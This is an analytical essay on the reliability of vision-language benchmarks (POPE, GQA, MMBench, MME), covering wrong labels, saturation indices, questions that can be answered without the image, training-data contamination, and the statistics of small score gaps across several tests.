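RePOPE's labels are the consensus of two people, and Neuhaus and Hein do not report how often the two disagreed. RePOPE covers only the COCO version of POPE, so the larger version with images from GQA and A-OKVQA keeps its original labels.

Dropping the ambiguous questions affects the ranking as much as correcting the wrong labels. The 26B model answered yes to about 96 more of the questions with wrong or ambiguous labels than the 78B model did, and the published counts imply that roughly 40 to 80 of these were ambiguous. Someone who counts a teddy bear as a bear might keep some of the ambiguous questions and would get a somewhat different ranking.

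The new labels are also no longer balanced. On the random split, the answer is yes for 1,159 questions and no for 1,615. Neuhaus and Hein warn that this can bias accuracy. It also affects F1, because false alarms weigh more when fewer objects are present. Recalculating F1 from each model's error rates as if half the answers were yes reduces the 78B model's lead over the 26B model from 2.8 to 1.7 points, but Ovis2-4B stays first and the 26B model rises only to eighth. The imbalance therefore explains part of the change in ranking but not most of it.

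An earlier correction supports the main finding. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2024) introduced POPE-R, a revised version of POPE, in *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate*. They found a plate labeled as a bowl, a computer monitor labeled as a TV, and confusion between cars and carriages. They also removed cases that people could not settle, such as whether a table with only a bag on it is a dining table. Their paper describes the wrong labels as "a few" in one place and "numerous" in another, and gives no count.

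Their scores still allow a rough comparison with RePOPE. On the random split, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 85.8% to 91.2% and Gemini-Pro-Vision's from 85.2% to 91.0%. For both models, recall rose by more than ten points and precision fell by two or three, the same directions as in RePOPE. The reported precision, recall and share of yes answers imply that about 42% of the questions in POPE-R's random split have the answer yes. The figure for RePOPE is also 42%. So two teams working separately seem to have removed or reversed a similar share of POPE's yes-labels.

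Rankings of unrelated models are an unfavorable case, because such models can differ a lot in how readily they say yes. Two results for methods are more reassuring:

- Lin and colleagues have several copies of a model debate each answer. With Gemini-Pro-Vision, this raised accuracy on the random split by 2.3 points under the old labels and 3.1 under the new ones.
- Ding and Zhang compared SpecLook with SpecEyes, an older method for speeding up models that zoom into images. On the adversarial split, a gain of 1.3 points on POPE became at least 1.6 on RePOPE, and the methods stayed in the same order.

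The gain grew in both cases, as we would expect if wrong labels had been hiding part of a real difference. But both teams were evaluating their own methods, and researchers whose gain disappeared under corrected labels would have less reason to report that result. Lin and colleagues also made the corrections themselves, and people who know their method's answers may check a label more closely when it contradicts one of those answers.

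Rescoring with RePOPE needs no new model runs, since only the labels change. A paper that reports a half-point gain on POPE could add the corrected score with little extra work.

### GQA

GQA has had only a small audit. In *CHIRP*, Roger, Humane and colleagues (2025) checked 100 random questions by hand and found that 9% had a wrong reference answer (95% interval 3.4% to 14.6%). One question asks whether there is a cup near the plate. The reference answer is "no" because there is a mat near the plate, but there is also a cup near it. Errors like this are expected because GQA's question engine relies on scene graphs and treats any object that nobody marked in them as absent.

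If 9% of GQA's labels are wrong, a perfect model would score about 91%, close to the 89.3% that Hudson and Manning measured for people. Exact-match scoring lowers scores further. With both problems, automatic scoring matched a human grader's judgment on only 75% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers in the sample.

Most of the wrong labels in GQA may cancel out when two models are compared. The error rate alone is therefore not enough to establish Roger and colleagues' conclusion that two models within three points of each other on GQA could be equally good.

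Method B's 0.4-point lead is about 50 questions, and at a 9% error rate test-dev would have about 1,130 wrong reference answers. If exactly one of the two methods matched the wrong answer on a tenth of these, B would have to match about 80 and A about 30 for the errors to produce the whole lead. A split this uneven would almost never happen by chance, but a systematic difference between the methods could cause it, for example if B answers more often that small objects are absent and the scene graphs tend to omit such objects.

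### MMBench and MME

The closest thing to an audit of MMBench is a filter in *DatBench*. DatologyAI tested 27 models, none larger than about ten billion parameters, on 4,329 MMBench entries and picked out the 152 that every model answered incorrectly. GPT-5.2 then checked each of these against the image and the reference answer. It rejected 107, or 2.5% of the 4,329 entries, marking 82 as ambiguous and 75 as incorrectly labeled (some were both).

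This figure could be too low or too high. Like the filter that MMBench's makers used, DatologyAI's method misses a wrong label if even one model gives the same wrong answer. But DatologyAI told GPT-5.2 to reject a question when in doubt, and no person reviewed its decisions, so some rejected questions may have correct labels. The 4,329 entries, like the 4,377 in LMMs-Eval, probably come from the first version of MMBench and include rotated copies of the same question. In that case, the 107 entries would represent far fewer than 107 separate mistakes. The rate may be low partly because MMBench's makers had already filtered the questions.

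No one appears to have published an audit of MME's answer key. *DatBench* rejected many questions from MME-RealWorld, up to half in one part, but that is a different test with a similar name. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger audit of 18 image tests, which did not include any of the four discussed here. Human reviewers confirmed faults in 1,569 of the 23,250 items.

An audit of MME would be quick, because the subtasks where one label can change the score most (by up to 7.5 points) have only 20 or 30 images each. The existence subtask is a good place to start, because five models in the original study each missed exactly one of its 60 questions. If they all missed the same question, its label is worth rechecking.

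## What saturation is and where the four tests stand

Researchers often call a test saturated when its top scores are as close together as POPE's, but they use the word for three different conditions:

- **Ceiling:** the best scores are near the highest that anyone can get.
- **Plateau:** the best scores have stopped rising.
- **Lost separation:** the test can no longer show which of the best models is better.

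A test can have one of these without the others. For example, two models that score 98% and 99% are both near the ceiling, but a test with 100,000 questions would easily separate them.

GQA scores have levelled off far below the human score of 89.3%. LXMERT, a leading model in 2019, scored about 60%, LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 62%, and the better of the two LLaVA-NeXT versions in the LMMs-Eval results scores 64%. Exact matching and wrong labels hold scores down, but so does the choice of models to study. Many papers still start from LLaVA-1.5-7B, and a method that deletes visual tokens can hardly raise a 2023 model far above its original score. These papers compare methods by tenths of a point, while the best of the three models above is still about 25 points below people.

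### The saturation index

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a test saturated if its top models are statistically alike and also close to the best score the test allows. If the models are alike but the ceiling may be higher, they call the test stagnated. Their index compares the best model's score, *s*₁, with the fifth-best model's, *s*₅:

standard error of the gap = √(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*m* + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)/*m*)

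*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/standard error

index = exp(−*R*²)

The index is 1 if the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows.

| Band | Index | *R* |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | below 0.01 | above 2.15 |
| Low | 0.01 to 0.3 | 1.10 to 2.15 |
| Moderate | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.60 to 1.10 |
| High | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.32 to 0.60 |
| Very high | 0.9 and above | below 0.32 |

A gap that just reaches statistical significance (*R* = 1.96) gives an index of 0.02. On a test in the moderate band, the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models is therefore already too small to be statistically significant.

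Akhtar and colleagues set *m* to the square root of the number of questions, *n*, where an ordinary standard error would use *n* itself. Their tests range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they did not want the largest ones to look unsaturated merely because of their size.

This choice changes the results a lot. On MATH-500, a test with 500 mathematics problems, the top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%. With *m* = √500 ≈ 22.4, the standard error is 3.4 points and the index is 0.92, which is very high. With *m* = 500, the standard error would be 0.7 points and the index 0.14, which is low. When Akhtar and colleagues switched from √*n* to *n*, only 18.3% of the tests stayed in the same band, although the order of the tests remained similar (a rank correlation of 0.92). The index is therefore better for ranking tests than for deciding whether a test is saturated.

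The index also cannot detect a ceiling, because it uses the best model's score in place of one. LiveBench, a text test with regularly updated questions, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, compared the index with the top score on each test. The mathematics tests with a high index had nearly perfect top scores, but most writing tests and some question-answering tests had a high index even though their top scores were well below perfect. Majumdar attributes this to prompts that do not contain enough information to determine the expected answer. GQA may have a milder form of this problem, since a photograph does not show whether the expected answer is "bike" or "bicycle".

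### What speeds saturation

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 tests, which they took mainly from developers' reports and highly cited papers. Twenty-nine of the tests had a high or very high index. The study left out multimodal tests, so it has no results for MME, MMBench, GQA or POPE.

Age and size had the most consistent effects. The share of saturated tests rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old, though this trend alone was not statistically significant. Larger tests had a lower index, partly because of the formula: more questions reduce the standard error, which raises *R*.

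Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Popularity made no clear difference after accounting for age, and neither did using multiple-choice or template-based questions. Hiding the answers did not reduce saturation either. This suggests that MMBench's private test split may not protect it from saturation, but the evidence is limited because only four of the 60 tests were private.

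### The index applied to POPE

The 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested in 2025 allow a rough calculation for POPE. On the original labels, the first model has an average F1 of 90.1 and the fifth has 89.4. The calculation assumes that:

- these 17 open models can stand in for the best models of the time
- average F1 has the same standard error as an accuracy of the same size
- the two models' errors are independent, as in an unpaired comparison
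- answers about the same photograph are independent.

| Value of *m* | Standard error of the gap | *R* | Index | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √9,000 = 95 (the study's rule) | 4.4 points | 0.16 | 0.98 | Very high |
| 3,000 (one split) | 0.78 points | 0.89 | 0.45 | Moderate |
| 4,500 (allowing for the shared yes-questions) | 0.64 points | 1.09 | 0.30 | Moderate |
| 9,000 (all questions) | 0.45 points | 1.55 | 0.09 | Low |

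The band depends almost entirely on *m*. Even rounding affects the index: the models' counts give a gap of 0.61 points instead of 0.7, which raises the index in the last row to 0.16. But *R* is below 1.96 in every row, so an unpaired comparison cannot separate the first and fifth models.

The study's rule seems too strict for POPE. With a standard error of 4.4 points, a model would have to lead another by almost nine points to count as better. All 17 models score within 4.4 points of each other, so none would count as better than any other.

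Averaging also cancels much of the difference between the models, because different models lead on the random and adversarial splits. The gap between first and fifth place is 2.1 points on the random split and 1.7 on the adversarial one.

Neuhaus and Hein say their corrected labels have only a limited effect on saturation, because many models answer more than 90% of both yes-questions and no-questions correctly. Scores are still near the ceiling, but the corrected labels separate the top models better, doubling the gap between first and fifth place to 1.4 points. By the study's rule, the index falls from 0.98 to 0.86.

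### Where the four tests stand

The leading models of late 2026 appear to have no published scores on any of the four tests, so the table relies on slightly older or smaller models. A missing score does not prove saturation. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on two older text tests, and that developers may also drop a test because of its cost or for strategic reasons.

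| Test | High recent score | Ceiling | Plateau | Lost separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME | 2,550 of 2,800 (InternVL3-78B, 2025) | Fairly near | Possibly | Yes, among large open models |
| MMBench dev, version 1.1 | 94.2 (Kimi K2.5, 2026) | Near | No | Only among the top few |
| GQA | About 62 to 64 (older LLaVA models) | Far below the human score | Yes, for the models in common use | Unknown for leading models |
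| POPE | 91.1 F1 (InternVL3-8B, 2025) | Near the limit set by its labels | Probably | Yes |

**MME.** The five highest totals among large open models from 2024 and 2025 span 67 points, from 2,483 to 2,550. If such models answer both questions about an image correctly for 88% of images and only one correctly for another 10%, two totals must differ by about 90 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison. The largest InternVL3.5 model scored 2,526, slightly less than the older InternVL3-78B, so progress may have stopped.

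**MMBench.** This is the only one of the four for which scores of recent flagship models are easy to find. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*, a launch page from February 2026, gives these results on the dev split:

| Model | MMBench dev, version 1.1 | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.2 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 93.7 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 89.7 | 69.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.2 | 70.6 |
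| GPT-5.2 | 88.2 | 79.5 |

The top three models on MMBench are within about six questions of each other, but the six-point gap between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 is far too large to be sampling error. GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead of Kimi K2.5 on the harder MMMU-Pro, so refusals, prompts or answer parsing, rather than weaker vision, could explain its low MMBench score.

The index also depends on which models are included. For the top five in this table, the study's rule gives 0.55, which is moderate. NVIDIA's *qwen3.6 35b a3b*, a page about a much smaller model, lists 92.8 for that model and 92.6 for Qwen3.5-27B. If these two take fourth and fifth place, the index rises to 0.93, which is very high.

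**GQA.** A current leading model might score well above 64%, or it might lose points for wording its answers differently from the answer key. Without published scores for the leading models, it is unclear whether GQA would separate them.

On **POPE**, InternVL3-1B, with about one billion parameters, and the largest InternVL3.5 model, with 241 billion, both score 90.7. A hallucination test does not necessarily favor larger models, but POPE's wrong labels alone keep scores from rising much further.

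### Saturated for whom?

A test that cannot separate the best models may still be useful for comparing small models, compressed models or ablations. An ablation is a version of a method with one part removed to show what that part contributes.

This is clearly true when the models are far apart. The two InternVL models that tie on POPE score 69.9 and 87.4 on MMBench, and 1,934 and 2,526 on MME. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) compares five models with two to four billion parameters on MMBench questions translated into nine languages. Their averages range from 44.1 to 75.8, but four of the five are between 69.5 and 75.8, and the top two are 1.5 points apart.

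Similar models can be hard to separate even when their scores are far below a test's maximum. The practical ceiling for a compressed model is usually the uncompressed model's score. The uncompressed LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 61.9 on GQA, so method B, at 60.2, has only 1.7 points left to gain. Stronger compression would widen this gap and might separate A and B better.

Decoding methods show the same pattern. In *Disentangling Semantic Attention from Structural Bias in the Attention Manifold* (2026), F1 on POPE's random split rises from 83.4 with regular decoding to 89.9 with the best method. That is a clear gain over the baseline, but the best four methods are within 0.8 points of each other.

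A paired test can show whether a small gain is more than chance. Its *p*-value is the chance of a result at least as uneven as the one observed if the method being tested made no difference. *BTS* (2026) tested a decoding method called TGSC on a version of LLaVA-NeXT, with 1,000 questions from each POPE split.

| Split | Right only with TGSC | Right only without it | Gain in accuracy | *p* | Change in missed objects | Change in false alarms |
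|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16 | 4 | 1.2 points | 0.012 | −16 | +4 |
| Popular | 15 | 7 | 0.8 points | 0.13 | −15 | +7 |
| Adversarial | 14 | 13 | 0.1 points | 1.0 | −14 | +13 |

The gain on the random split is significant when tested alone, but not after a standard correction for the six comparisons that *BTS* reports for this model. So POPE can detect a gain of about one point when two versions disagree on only 2% of the questions.

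It is less clear what the method improved. The counts are exactly what we would expect if TGSC only turned no answers into yes answers. On the random split, 16 of the 20 changes were right, because the model had missed 95 objects and raised only six false alarms. On the adversarial split, where the absent objects are more plausible, 14 of 27 were right, about what chance would give. Neuhaus and Hein suspect that the random split is saturated on questions whose correct answer is no. If so, a method can gain little there except by making the model answer yes more often.

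A test is therefore still useful for comparing models if they have room to improve on it, they disagree on enough questions, and the questions measure what the method is supposed to change. *BTS* had enough disagreements on the random split, but it is doubtful whether those disagreements show less hallucination.

### Why close scores make errors matter more

Suppose that sampling, prompts and labels together add a random error with a standard deviation of half a point to the gap between two models. The chance that the worse model comes out ahead depends on the true gap:

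| True gap | Chance that the worse model leads |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.003% |
| 1 point | 2% |
| 0.5 points | 16% |
| 0.2 points | 34% |

If models' scores move closer together as a test ages, a half-point error that was once too small to matter can begin to decide their ranking, even if the error itself has not grown.

Questions that every model answers correctly also bring total scores closer together. Yuan and colleagues ran 12 models of very different strength on the 23,250 items in their audit, and the models' average accuracy was above 90% on 49.7% of them. If half of a test's questions are this easy, a four-point gap on the other half shrinks to about two points overall. These questions hardly affect a paired comparison, but a reader who sees only the totals cannot tell how many questions still separate the models.

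Systematic errors can be worse than the table suggests, because they may exceed the whole range of scores. Correcting POPE's labels moved InternVL2.5-78B and InternVL2.5-26B-MPO six points relative to each other, although all 17 models had originally scored within 4.4 points. Pairs of models with larger gaps were no less likely to change order under the new labels. Of the 42 pairs at least two points apart on POPE, 22 (52%) changed order, compared with 44 of the 94 closer pairs (47%).

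## Questions answerable without the image

Some questions are blind-solvable, meaning that a model can answer them correctly without the image. Method B's lead could therefore be repeatable without reflecting better vision. Interpreting a higher score as better perception requires assuming that the test has few blind-solvable questions or that both models gain equally from them.

A model can reach the right answer without the image in three ways:

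- **Common knowledge.** "What is the capital of Nebraska?" has the same answer with or without a map.
- **Regularities in the questions.** "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" contains its own answer. Other questions have a likely answer, which is how a model without images could get about 41% on GQA in 2019.
- **Memory.** The model may have met the question and its answer in training, which researchers call contamination.

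### The blind tests of 2024

The simplest check is to withhold the image. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), which introduced the test MMStar, reports results from this check for 22 language models and 16 vision-language models. On MMMU, a test of university-level problems, the vision-language model Sphinx-X-MoE scored 44.8% with images and 43.6% without them, while random guessing scores 22.1%. For 57.2% of the questions in ScienceQA, at least six of eight strong language models answered correctly from the text alone.

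MMBench was the only one of the four tests in the study, and far fewer of its questions could be answered without the image. The 16 vision-language models scored 58.3% to 82.4% with images and 8.7% to 26.2% without them. Guessing earns almost nothing under CircularEval, so the blind scores still show that some questions gave away their answers. These scores probably come from the first version of MMBench, before its makers removed more of these questions.

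MMStar's developers gave 22,401 questions from six benchmarks to eight language models and kept the 11,607 that at most two models could solve. Three experts then chose 1,500 of these for MMStar. *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks* (2024) reports that 366 of the 1,500 come from MMBench.

In *MMEVALPRO*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested language models without images and vision-language models with images on MMMU, ScienceQA and MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures. GPT-4o scored highest without images, averaging 53.0%. With images, the best vision-language model averaged 67.6%, but LLaVA-1.5-13B averaged 48.1%, less than GPT-4o without them.

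A benchmark can have a high blind score even if most of its questions require the image. Huang and colleagues classified only 3.0% of the MMMU questions as not needing the image, compared with 43.1% on ScienceQA. But GPT-4o scored 46.1% on MMMU without images, about 20 points above random guessing. Educated guesses or memory probably explain most of those 20 points.

Huang and colleagues added two questions to each original one, one about what the image shows and one about the knowledge needed. A model gets credit only if it answers all three correctly. Under this rule, GPT-4o without images fell to 8.1%, while the best vision-language model scored 31.2% and graduate students 62.9%. The rule filters out many lucky answers, but it also penalizes a model that solves the original problem and then makes a mistake on a related question.

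These results do not transfer directly to MME, GQA or POPE, which neither study included.

### Swapping images and questions

A missing image is an unusual input, and some models refuse to answer without one. Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*, instead replaced the image with one from another question. They also tried replacing only the question, and then both. Their study covers 23 tests, including all four discussed here. The scores below are for the majority vote of three models from Cambrian, an open family from 2024.

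| Test | Correct image and question | Wrong image | Wrong question | Both wrong | Estimated share answered from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 65 | 32 | 7 | 6 | 28% |
| POPE | 90 | 56 | 50 | 50 | 12% |
| MMBench, English | 84 | 37 | 72 | 31 | 9% |
| MME | 86 | 51 | 49 | 49 | 4% |

The last column is a rough correction for guessing. If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions from the text and otherwise does as well as with both inputs wrong, then

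*k* = (score with wrong image − score with both wrong)/(100 − score with both wrong)

For GQA, this gives (32 − 6)/(100 − 6), or 28%. The true share could be higher, because a wrong image can mislead a model that would have guessed correctly without an image.

A model that ignores either the image or the question scores close to chance on MME and POPE, because each image has questions with opposite answers. The question text alone helps a model much more on GQA, even though Hudson and Manning balanced its answers.

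MMBench has a different weakness, which is that models can often choose the right answer from the image and the options without the original question. The models scored 72% when they received the right image with a question from another item. An illustration in the study shows that the original answer options stayed in place. One example asks where the giraffe is, but offers the options "competitive", "parasitic", "symbiotic" and "predatory". The picture shows two creatures living together, and the model picks "symbiotic".

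A high MMBench score is therefore good evidence that a model can match pictures to short descriptions, but weaker evidence that it can find the detail a question asks about.

Newer models show similar patterns. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61% on GQA with the right image and 28% with a wrong one. On MMMU, it scored 48% and 35%, a much wider gap than Sphinx-X-MoE's in 2024. On MMStar, its score fell from 64% to 23%, so the filter against text-only answers still seems to work. But with the right image and a wrong question, it scored 35% on MMStar, whose makers had not filtered out questions that can be answered without reading them.

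### Removing the object from the picture

A model can use an image without using the part that shows the object in the question. Lan and colleagues tested this with photographs in which the object was present. They blacked out either the object's exact shape or a rectangle around it, and asked the models whether the object was there. For POPE, they also used an image editor to replace the object with something unrelated. The table gives the range across seven models, or six for the replaced objects.

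| Image | Yes answers, POPE | Yes answers, MME |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93–99% | 74–85% |
| Outline blacked out | 67–94% | 48–65% |
| Rectangle blacked out | 44–84% | 20–45% |
| Object replaced | 27–63% | – |

The correct answer after a replacement is no, but LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes 63% of the time. Qwen3-VL-4B did best, answering yes 27% of the time. These models apparently inferred the object from its surroundings, as someone might expect a baseball glove in a photograph of a baseball game.

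The results for blacked-out outlines are harder to interpret, because a black shape can still look like a giraffe and a person might reasonably say yes. The yes-rate fell further for every model when the rectangle hid the shape. The samples are also small. Only 117 photographs had a usable replacement, so LLaVA's 63% has a 95% margin of error of about nine points.

With a black image, accuracy on POPE and MME fell to between 50% and 57%, close to chance. On A-OKVQA, where questions often require outside knowledge and have four options, models still scored 38% to 51%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The text alone therefore helps much more on A-OKVQA than on POPE or MME. On POPE, models get help from parts of the photograph other than the object asked about.

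Accuracy can also stay the same when a model becomes less confident, because a model whose probability of a correct "yes" drops from 99% to 60% still gets the question right. On the POPE questions whose answer was yes, the average probability of "yes" fell from 93% with the original image to 77% with the outline blacked out and 61% with the rectangle blacked out.

### Letting models answer "unknown"

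A yes-or-no question forces a model to choose one or the other even if it can see very little, so Lan and colleagues added "unknown" as a third answer on POPE. With an all-black image, six of the seven models never chose "unknown", and InternVL3-8B chose it 11% of the time. All except Gemma 3 answered "no" to nearly every question. This does not show that the models are overconfident, because "no" is the correct answer when a black image contains none of the objects asked about.

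Images mixed with 75% random noise are a better test because the object is still there but hard to see. Qwen3-VL-32B answered "unknown" 81% of the time and Gemma 3 78%. Four other models almost never did, and they answered 62% to 74% of the questions correctly. Their answers contained some information and earned credit for it, while "unknown" counted as wrong.

Free descriptions gave a similar result. AMBER tests which objects a model mentions when it describes a picture. When Lan and colleagues blacked out three quarters of each image, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the original picture rose from 5–8% to 9–12%. The models' resistance to missing detail is therefore not limited to yes-or-no questions, although the share of the original picture's objects that they mentioned fell by 11 to 22 points.

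### Blurring the relevant region

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, examined a less drastic change. Software located the region of the image that each question was about and blurred it. Zhang then measured how far the model's probabilities for the next word had moved:

sensitivity = sum over all words of *p* × log(*p*/*q*)

where *p* is a word's probability with the original image and *q* its probability with the blurred one. If "yes" falls from 99% to 95% and "no" takes the difference, the result is about 0.02. If "yes" falls to 90%, it is about 0.07. Zhang calls a question insensitive for a model if the result is below 0.05.

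Across six models, about 42% of the POPE questions were insensitive. The study also included two newer tests of visual perception, but not MME, MMBench or GQA. The proportion of insensitive questions ranged from 40% to 97% across all combinations of model and test.

This does not mean that models ignore the image on 42% of POPE. When Zhang blurred the whole image for one model, only 6% of questions were insensitive. Also, half of POPE's questions are about an object that is not in the image. For these, the software can at best pick a region containing something similar, and blurring that region should not change a correct "no".

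Zhang also trained a simple classifier on the output of each model's vision encoder for 83 insensitive questions. The classifier correctly distinguished blurred from original images 72% to 79% of the time, but the models' most likely answer changed on only 2% to 11% of the questions. Zhang concludes that the encoder's output reflects the blur but the language model does not use that information. However, the classifier may have learned only to recognize blur, and a visibly blurred image can still contain the information needed to answer the question.

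Questions that were insensitive for one model tended to be insensitive for others, with an average rank correlation of 0.55 on POPE. Two compression methods will therefore probably agree on many of these questions. They will probably also agree on many of the questions that models still answered after Li, Chen and colleagues deleted tokens at random.

### Leaked questions and shared training data

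If a model has memorized test questions, it can answer them without the image, and its score will overstate how well it does on new ones. MM-Detect, a set of contamination checks from 2024, tests for memorization in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, it compares accuracy before and after shuffling the options, because a model that has memorized an item may do worse when its options move. For image captions, it hides a word and has the model fill it in, then repeats this after translating the caption into another language and back. A model that succeeds only with the original wording has probably seen the caption before.

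The developers found signs of contamination in both commercial and open models. Some of it seemed to come from the language model's training, before a vision encoder was connected. They did not examine any of the four tests directly, and the option check would not work on POPE, MME or GQA, which have no options to shuffle. Even on MMBench, a drop in score after shuffling could come from a model's preference for certain letters.

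The MMStar paper proposes another measure, called multi-modal leakage. It is a vision-language model's score without images minus the score of the language model it was built from, or zero if the difference is negative. If training with images improves answers without images, the model may have memorized test questions during that training.

By this measure, Sphinx-X-MoE has a leakage of 17.9 points on MMMU, because its language model scored only 25.7%. But the same model scored 35.1% when the prompt included two example questions with answers, which make a model less likely to refuse or to use the wrong format. With that score as the baseline, the leakage falls to 8.5 points. On MMBench, it falls from 11.9 to 3.2 points. Much of the measured leakage may therefore come from fewer refusals and formatting errors rather than from memorized questions.

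Training on data from the same source as a test is common and openly reported, and it differs from training on leaked test questions. LLaVA-1.5's published training data include questions from GQA's training split. These are not the test-dev questions, but a model trained on them learns GQA's most frequent answers as well as the expected wording, and knowing the frequent answers helps it guess when it cannot see an object clearly.

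A benchmark's images can also appear in a model's training data. POPE's photographs come from COCO's 2014 validation set, most of which moved into the training set when COCO reorganized its data in 2017. The training data of a model trained on the 2017 version may therefore include many of POPE's photographs, perhaps with captions that name the objects, even if it includes no POPE questions.

This matters more when a paper compares different models or training data. If only one of two models has trained on GQA's questions, a two-point lead on GQA could come from that training. It doesn't make a comparison between two methods unfair if both start from the same trained model.

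### When shortcuts cancel and when they do not

Someone who trusts controlled comparisons can accept that many questions are answerable without the image and still argue that a small score gap between two models is meaningful. If both models answer the same share of these questions correctly, the gap has to come from the questions that need the image.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, 400 can be answered without the image. If two models do equally well on those 400, a two-point difference on the other 600 shrinks to 1.2 points overall, but the model with better vision still scores higher.

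Now suppose that the model with weaker vision has the stronger language component:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on 400 blind-solvable questions | 340 (85%) | 360 (90%) |
| Correct on 600 questions that need the image | 372 (62%) | 360 (60%) |
| Total score | 71.2% | 72.0% |

Model D leads by 0.8 points although model C is better on the questions that need vision. In general, if a share *s* of the questions is blind-solvable,

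total gap = (1 − *s*) × gap on questions that need the image + *s* × gap on blind-solvable questions

When *s*, the share of questions answerable without the image, is 40%, the model with weaker vision scores higher overall if its advantage in language is more than 1.5 times the other model's advantage in vision.

Madaan and colleagues report a possible real case on GQA, where Cambrian-8B scored 64% and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61%. With the wrong image, they scored 32% and 28%. Cambrian led by three points with the right image and four with the wrong one, so better guessing could explain its entire lead. These totals do not prove this, because Cambrian may also have answered more of the image-dependent questions correctly.

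To remove the shortcut, it is better to compare models on the questions that neither can answer blind than to subtract each model's blind score. MMStar calls the resulting difference multi-modal gain, and by this measure Qwen3-VL-8B is slightly ahead, by 33 points to 32. But subtraction can be unfair to a model that guesses well. If two models answer every question correctly with the image, and get 30% and 40% without it, their gains are 70 and 60 points even though they do equally well with images.

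If the shares estimated from the swapping study apply, about 3,500 of GQA's 12,578 test-dev questions are answerable from text. Method B's 50-question lead over method A could come entirely from doing 1.4 percentage points better on those questions. On MMBench dev, only about 115 questions would be answerable from text, so B would have to do almost nine points better on them to gain its ten-question lead. A gap that large is unlikely between two methods that share a language model, unless one of them changes how much the model relies on the text.

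Separating the questions also makes the comparison less precise. In the invented example, model C leads by 12 questions on the 600 that need the image. If the two models disagree on 10% of those questions, that lead is about 1.5 standard errors. A single blind run also cannot separate the questions on POPE or MME, because a model that guesses will answer about half of them correctly. Researchers would need several models or repeated guesses to tell which questions can be answered from the text alone.

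## Whether small gains on several tests add up

A gain too small to trust on one test may become convincing if it recurs on several. Papers on visual token compression often rely on this reasoning. For example, *Spectral Heat Flow for Conservative Token Condensation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) evaluates its method on GQA, MMBench, MMBench-CN (its Chinese version), MME, POPE, VizWiz, ScienceQA, VQA v2 and TextVQA. Supporters of controlled comparisons can argue that a method that leads on all nine cannot have been lucky every time. This is probably their best argument, and whether it works depends on how independent the nine results are.

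### The sign test

The sign test counts wins and ignores their size. If methods A and B are equally good, B has an even chance of winning each test, leaving ties aside. The chance that B wins all nine is then 0.5⁹, or 0.002. B would win at least eight 2% of the time and at least seven 9% of the time. (These figures double if a similar result for A would have counted too.)

If the nine tests amount to only three independent ones, the chance of a clean sweep is 0.5³, or 0.125, which is weak evidence.

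B can fairly easily win all nine tests by chance. Suppose the gap on each test is the sum of two chance errors of the same typical size, one specific to that test and one shared by all nine. The gaps on any two tests then have a correlation of 0.5. B wins all nine only if the shared error is large enough to outweigh the specific error least favorable to B. This is as likely as one particular value being the largest of ten similar values, so it happens one time in ten.

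Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, give a formula for the effective number of independent tests. Applied to a table of correlations, it becomes

effective number = *n*² / (sum of all squared correlations)

where the sum includes each test's correlation of 1 with itself. For nine tests with correlations of 0.5, the sum is 9 + 72 × 0.25 = 27, and the effective number is 81/27 = 3.

Several things can produce a shared error. If a method involves training, all nine scores usually come from the same training run. A method that shortens replies may gain on every test scored by exact match. MMBench and MMBench-CN contain the same questions in two languages, so if those questions happen to suit method B, it will score higher on both. Methods that need no training should have less shared error, so gains on all nine tests are better evidence for them.

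Researchers can also choose which tests to report. If they compare two equally good methods, A and B, on 12 independent tests, B will win at least nine of them 7% of the time. If they then leave out the tests B lost, B will appear to win every test.

### How strongly the tests agree

Tests can measure the same ability and still have independent errors. If nine tests all measured whether a model can tell if an object is in a picture, but each used different photographs, luck would be unlikely to explain nine wins, but the wins would show only one improvement, in recognizing objects. Most published correlations between tests measure this kind of overlap in ability, because they come from comparing many different models.

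In *Redundancy Principles*, Zhang and colleagues rank the same models on two tests and calculate the rank correlation:

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. They calculated this between whole tests only for four mathematics tests and 37 models, so their study has no figures for any pair of GQA, MMBench, MME and POPE. The mathematics tests agreed less than one might expect. MathVista had the lowest correlations with the others, partly because 30 to 40% of its questions are not really mathematical. When Zhang and colleagues removed general questions about images from it, the correlations rose.

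They also compared the 20 abilities within MMBench. Most pairs of abilities correlated above 0.6 among the 50 weakest models, but the correlations were clearly lower among the 50 strongest. Zhang and colleagues explain that weak models tend to improve at everything together. The same two tests can therefore look redundant in one group of models and distinct in another. Sha and Zhao found an extreme case with two text tests, MATH and MuSR, whose correlation was about 0.5 across 4,576 models but −0.64 in a subset of 188.

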